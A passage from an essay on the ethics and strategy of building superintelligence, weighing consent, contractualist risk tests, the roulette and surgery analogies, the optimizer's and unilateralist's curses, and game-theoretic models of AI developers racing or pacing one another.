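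Paying everyone in advance is possible in principle. By the figures Jones uses for Americans, a person would need to be paid about $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death. For eight billion people, that comes to $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Lower figures for poorer countries would reduce the total, but in the example, the risk from building now is 20%, not 1%. A company could instead offer everyone a share of the benefits, such as free access to the cures. Most people would value that highly, but it would be worth nothing to someone who doesn't want a much longer life.

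The legal scholar Charles Fried proposed that people might agree to let each other impose ordinary risks of death, because each of them gains the freedom to drive or run a factory in return. Under Sven Ove Hansson's similar test for public policy, a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. These arguments work well for traffic but are weaker for superintelligence, because a farmer in Kenya can't impose anything like the same risk on an AI company in return. The company could still meet Hansson's test if it shared the benefits widely enough.

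### What each person could reject

Contractualism is the view that an act is right only if the people affected could not reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Its best-known defender, T. M. Scanlon, holds that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large loss to one. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018), a contractualist would save Ann from a terminal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

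Whether it is justifiable to impose a risk can depend on whether people's complaints are judged before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If we count full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the vaccines are worth 8 and 9.99 to each child beforehand, so every child should prefer the riskier one. Frick would use it, because he judges complaints by each person's prospects before the event (the ex ante test). The ex post test judges complaints by how people actually fare, and it favours the safer vaccine. About 1,000 children would die with the riskier one, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with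 a paralysed leg. Scanlon favoured the ex post test but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

In the three-state example, the ex ante test favors building now. A healthy 20-year-old would lose about 200 years of expected life if people built now instead of waiting. A patient with two years left would lose about 1,100 years if people waited, because the patient would almost certainly die during the wait. The patient has the strongest complaint, and a contractualist cannot outweigh it by adding up the smaller complaints of the young.

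Rüger objects that the ex ante test gives too much importance to who knows what. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. You must choose whether he shoots the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or the other 25, who will survive with minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one, and each has slightly better prospects if you let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make it right to let someone die.

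The same problem arises with the patient. If nobody knew who would die during a ten-year wait, each person in the example would have a complaint against waiting of only about 80 years. Once doctors diagnose the people who are going to die, some of them have a complaint of about 1,100 years, even though the same number of people die.

The ex post test has a different difficulty. With a million independent risks, somebody will almost certainly die and so have a complaint. But a risk of extinction falls on everyone at once, so in the example, building now has an 80% chance of killing nobody and a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the test gives full weight to complaints that may never arise, it rules out any technology with any chance of causing extinction. It also rules out waiting, since the patient would have an equally strong complaint if the technology turned out to be safe. If the test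 discounts complaints by their probability, it becomes much more like the ex ante test.

Some people would also bear the risk without wanting the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with air travel. Debris from a plane kills him. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from a society where people may follow their own values, even when this puts others at a small risk. That reply is reasonable for falling debris, but it would be strange to tell Jeb he must accept a 20% chance of death so that other people can live for 1,400 years.

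### Roulette and surgery

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that AI companies are playing "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let them, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy had gone further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They think superintelligence is more dangerous than a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, which kills with a probability of about 17%, because nobody can control an AI that keeps improving itself, any more than an ant can control a football game going on around it.

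Bostrom replies directly to this comparison with a surgery analogy. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live only several more months without a bypass operation. The operation might kill them immediately, or it might give them many more years in better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die first.

| | Forced Russian roulette | Surgery on a dying patient | Building superintelligence |
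|---|---|---|---|
| Have the people at risk agreed? | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| What happens if nobody acts? | They live on as before | They die within months | They die after about 40 years on average |
| What does success bring them? | Nothing | Years of better health | Possibly centuries of life |
| Can waiting reduce the risk? | No | Yes, if a better surgeon comes along | Yes, if safety research works |
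| Who dies if it goes wrong? | The victim | The patient | Everyone |

Russian roulette is a good comparison for the lack of consent but a poor one for the stakes, because its victim is not ill and gains nothing by surviving a round except the life they already had. Someone who thinks only about roulette will see no reason to accept any risk, and will overlook the people who die while the technology is delayed.

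Surgery is a better comparison for the stakes, but it assumes consent, which critics of AI companies say is missing. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without permission commits a serious wrong, even if the operation succeeds. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because the patient can't be asked, but most people can be asked whether they accept the risks of AI.

The analogy also makes the illness look more urgent than it is for most people. Unlike a heart patient with a few months left, a 20-year-old with sixty years left would have good reason to wait for a better surgeon. In a real hospital, each patient could decide separately, but superintelligence is more like a single operation on a whole ward, in which some patients are dying, some are healthy, and a mistake kills them all.

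Häggström's comparison is a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. If one passenger were having a heart attack, though, the five minutes could be worth the risk to that person but not to the others. This version is closer to the disagreement over AI, because the passengers want different things and the driver can't satisfy them all.

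### Does delay wrong the people who die waiting?

Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting them die. On one view of rights that Nozick describes, failing to give people something they badly need does not violate their rights. An AI company that waited would, on this view, violate nobody's rights, even if its technology could have saved millions. If it built the technology and killed everyone, it would violate everyone's right to life.

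In the example, building now kills 20 of every 100 people alive today in expectation. If people wait, about 22 die of ordinary causes and about 4 die in a later catastrophe. Waiting is better if a death caused by the technology counts for more than about 1.4 times as much as a death from ordinary causes during the wait. Most people who think this distinction matters would probably give deaths caused by the technology at least that much weight.

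For a government, unlike a company, the distinction between doing and allowing harm could favor permitting the technology. A ban would stop someone else from helping, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than like staying on the beach. If the government instead lets companies build, it only allows them to take a risk that could kill people.

A defender of a ban can answer that governments exist partly to protect people from being killed by others. It would be right to hold back a lifeguard whose rescue had a one-in-five chance of drowning everyone on the beach. Nozick also writes that people who stop someone from playing Russian roulette on them owe that person nothing, and that residents who forbid a nearby factory from using a dangerous process don't have to compensate its owner. This seems right about the companies, but it doesn't settle what anyone owes the patients, who were not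 threatening anybody. If the young insist on a delay that mostly protects them, it would be fair for them to pay for more medical research in the meantime.

### Consent from eight billion people

In medicine, a patient can refuse any treatment. If everyone had the same right to refuse a new technology, one person could stop it, and Häggström accepts that such a veto would have prevented most of the progress that made people rich. But Hansson argues that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because some people would have no way to opt out. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead. In his 2025 paper, he calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he says companies should have at least the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

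The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The two conditions roughly match the two parts of informed consent, in which a doctor explains the risks and the patient decides whether to take them. Stuart Russell described much the same standard in January 2026, in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*. He added that companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

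In the three-state example, scientists could not honestly agree that building was safe until they knew which state the world was in. The Statement would therefore lead to a pause for research, and the danger is that the pause would never end. Consensus could be especially slow to reach, since a few dissenting experts might be enough to prevent it.

Polls can measure public support for a ban, but the results depend on the wording. The institute also published a survey of 2,000 US adults in October 2025, which found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who would accept the technology after a delay with people who would always refuse it, and these groups would disagree once it was proven safe. The wording also doesn't mention what people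 would lose by waiting. A question about delaying cancer cures by ten years might get very different answers, and so might one about a 20% chance that everyone dies.

A vote would have more authority than a poll, but a national election is a poor way to get consent for a global risk. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so American voters could accept the risk for themselves but not for the other 96%. About three in ten people are under 18, and very few of them can vote, though they have some of the strongest reasons to prefer a delay.

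Votes also don't reflect how much each person has at stake. With the example's risks, waiting improves the chance of a very long life for anyone with more than about an 84% chance of surviving the next ten years. Even most people in their fifties have better odds than that. If everyone voted in their own interest, waiting would win easily, although each dying patient stands to lose more than five times as much from waiting as a 20-year-old stands to gain. The ex ante test produces the opposite result because it gives priority to the patient.

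A strict believer in side constraints would reject both results. If building superintelligence violates the rights of everyone it endangers, a majority can't waive those rights for the minority, just as it can't vote to play Russian roulette with them. But by the same argument, a government couldn't approve a coal plant or a motorway, since either will probably kill someone who voted against it. Majority consent is a more plausible justification when the risk is small, the benefits reach everyone, and no group is always on the losing side. A 20% risk of extinction clearly fails the first condition.

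## Who does the calculating

For now, a few companies largely decide how fast to build superintelligence, without a world vote on the question. Even if expected value is the right standard for judging their choices, it may be the wrong procedure for them to follow, because their estimates contain errors and they are competing for an enormous prize.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high, so on average it will turn out worse than the analyst expected. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) gave this effect its name. In their example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so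 the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better. If the true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from the 0.22 they had first published.

The same thing could happen under a risk ceiling. Suppose a company has to keep the risk of catastrophe below 4% and draws up ten safety plans. All ten actually carry a 5% risk, but the company's estimates are typically off by about one percentage point. The lowest estimate will then be about 3.5% on average, and there is an 82% chance that at least one plan will appear to meet the limit. The company could then, in good faith, submit a plan that exceeds the limit.

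In the three-state example, building now beats waiting by only 2.35. If the two options were equally good and each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 5, the estimates would differ by 5.6 on average, so a lead of 2.35 would be very weak evidence that building now is better.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, and to move less reliable estimates further. Suppose the analyst would have expected both options to be worth about 20, give or take 5. If the estimate of 28 for building now has a typical error of 10, and the estimate of 25.65 for waiting has a typical error of 5, they should fall to 21.6 and 22.8, which puts waiting ahead. But if the two errors were swapped, the correction would increase building's lead. The remedy also requires a sensible starting expectation, which is hard to find for a technology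 with no precedent.

### One mistaken developer is enough

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for people to hunt. Many others could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate what happens when any one of several people can act for the whole group. The decision is made by the most optimistic person, who is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

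If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a launch safe, the chance that at least one of them launches is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five developers and an independent 20% chance of error each, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the model, all five are unbiased and want what is best for everyone.

The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a decision, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The table assumes that each of the five developers also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

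| Who must agree to a launch | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Any three of the five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together, and every number in the table would be 20%.

In the three-state example, pausing for two years to discover the true state scored 30.7, compared with 28 for building now. Suppose that after the pause, each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of mistaking a dangerous state for a safe one, and any of them can launch alone. The score falls to just under 28, so pausing is no better than building now. If three of the five must agree to launch, the score rises to about 30.5.

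Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a remedy for developers who can't consult each other. Each should ask what the launch would probably be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake. In their model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two decision-makers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. This works well if all the developers follow the advice, but a reckless one can still launch.

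### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A developer who would prefer to wait may still decide to build because a less careful rival is about to. Amodei relies partly on this argument when he writes that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

The argument can be put in terms of expected value. Take a developer with the impersonal view, on which waiting scored 33.25 and building now 28. Suppose a careless rival would build now with a 30% risk of catastrophe, which scores 0.70 × 35 = 24.5. If the rival builds with probability q whenever the developer waits, waiting is really worth

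24.5q + 33.25(1 − q)

This is less than 28 when q is above 60%, so a developer who is confident that the rival will go ahead should build first.

In this sum, the developer assumes that building first stops the rival from building at all. If the rival builds anyway, and either system could independently cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The score is then 19.6, which is worse than leaving the rival to build alone. The developer also assumes that its own system is the safer one. Its rival may believe the same about itself, and they can't both be right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "Saviour's Trap".

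Finally, q may depend on what the developer does. If a company announces that it must race because its rivals will, it gives them the same reason to hurry.

### Two correct calculations

Competition can raise the risk of catastrophe even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two developers will share profits of 100 if no catastrophe occurs. They get 50 each if they proceed at the same pace, but if only one rushes, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. The risk is 5% if both are careful, 12% if one rushes and 20% if both do. The table gives one developer's expected profit.

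| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.88 × 40 = 35.2 |
| Developer rushes | 0.88 × 60 = 52.8 | 0.80 × 50 = 40 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, rushing has the higher expected value for each side whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then has an expected value of 40 instead of the 47.5 it would have had if neither rushed, and the risk to everyone is 20% instead of 5%.

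A more dangerous technology can make cooperation easier. If the risk were 25% with one developer rushing and 35% with both, rushing alone would yield only 45, so a developer with a careful rival would stay careful. But if the rival rushed, rushing would still be better, yielding 32.5 compared with 30 for staying careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

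Carlsmith thinks competition over AI may be closer to a stag hunt than people assume. In his example, a country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country should too. If the rival isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk and is worthwhile only if the country values a world it leads at more than 1.8 times a world with shared power. He warns that some governments may not believe in the danger at all and would rush whatever others did.

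### What the race models find

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman produced an early formal model that treats the race as a single choice of how much safety to give up. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the team with the highest score wins, and each team can raise its score by cutting safety. A team that does so encourages its competitors to cut safety too.

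*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of market structure. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In the model, though, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down as well.

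That response may be weak. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, returns to the scenario in which three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one company nearly stops its capability research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to such research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three slow down, development takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Under the payoff and death rate from the three-state example, the common rule would be worth about 28.5 to people alive today, compared with about 8.4 for the race.

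The difference arises because a company in the race bears only a third of the danger it adds, and delay helps its rivals win the market. It will accept another month's delay only if this cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under the common rule. Most of that 8.3 comes from competition for the market, but Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't measure its actual strength.

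In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about cooperation without a government. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The result depends on the effective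 hazard, which is the constant level of danger that would make racing worth the same to the firms:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace together.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, so neither firm would gain by changing course alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing at full speed is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, making cooperation easier. But the firms in this model care only about their profits, so they might not slow down even when the danger is far too large for everyone else.

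Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that can hide its best models can build a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if models can't stay hidden for long. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers firms that can stop but never restart. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

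In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said they would favor slowing down if everyone else did. That makes a stag hunt more plausible, though such statements are easy to make. A RAND model suggests that the incentives will keep favoring acceleration.

### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so pushes its competitors to copy it. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that the companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the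 whole field.

Whether this influence makes the world safer depends on its size and on how much risk the second company adds. Suppose a rival would build with a 30% risk whether or not a second company joined in. If the second company adds an independent 20% risk, its example would have to cut the rival's risk below 12.5% to make the world safer overall. If it adds only 5%, cutting the rival's risk to about 26% would be enough. The race to the top is therefore a reasonable strategy for a very careful company, but not for one that is only slightly more careful than its competitors.

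Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting such a company set the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, or to take better-paid jobs at the companies they check.

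This is a good reason not to rely on a company's own estimates, especially since even an unbiased company would tend to overrate its favorite plan. It is a weaker objection to common rules that the company supports. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want regulation because it relieves the pressure on them to cut safety, in which case their interests and the public's would overlap.

Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race. A lead of a few months gives it only a few months for that work. If it drops out, the other developers keep creating the danger. Carlsmith also takes seriously the risk that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. He thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off, but he still supports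 serious efforts to make restraint possible.

The US lead over China in AI may be larger than it looks. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the US could match China's research speed with a fraction of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and running AI for customers. Parrack adds that racing has drawbacks too, since failed training runs, a forced pause and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

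The advantage wouldn't protect the US for long if it stopped completely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a country with a ninth of its rival's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up if the rival stopped. China could catch up sooner if it stole American models, or if export controls on chips failed. Parrack therefore makes a good case for slowing down while staying ahead, but not for stopping. The argument also supports having the government slow all US companies together, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead to American competitors first.

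### Rules fixed in advance

A shared rule removes many opportunities for these mistakes. A company that may not launch before a certain date has no reason to search for the plan with the most flattering estimate, and one over-optimistic developer can't decide for everyone. Rivals can also check whether a company is following a simple rule much more easily than they can check its calculations.

If nobody is allowed to change a rule, it stays in force even after good news. In the three-state example, suppose researchers find after two years that building is safe. Launching then is worth about 33 to people alive today, while sticking to a ten-year wait is worth 27. Before anyone knows the state, the fixed wait has an expected value of 25.65 for them, compared with 28 if five error-prone developers make the decision after two years. On the impersonal view, the fixed wait is better, at 33.25 against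 about 30.

Even on the impersonal view, a very strict rule can stay in place too long. In Binder's model, waiting could stop being worthwhile once the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%, because civilisation also faces other dangers. Carlsmith similarly warns people who insist on formal proof of safety, and adds that the right standard could change if unapproved projects were catching up.

However, a company that wanted to launch would have an incentive to claim that a rival was catching up. A government could reduce this problem by writing the exceptions into the rule, for instance by allowing faster development only if its own inspectors found that a rival had passed a stated level of computing power. Companies would have less room for wishful estimates, but the exceptions would cover only changes that somebody had foreseen.
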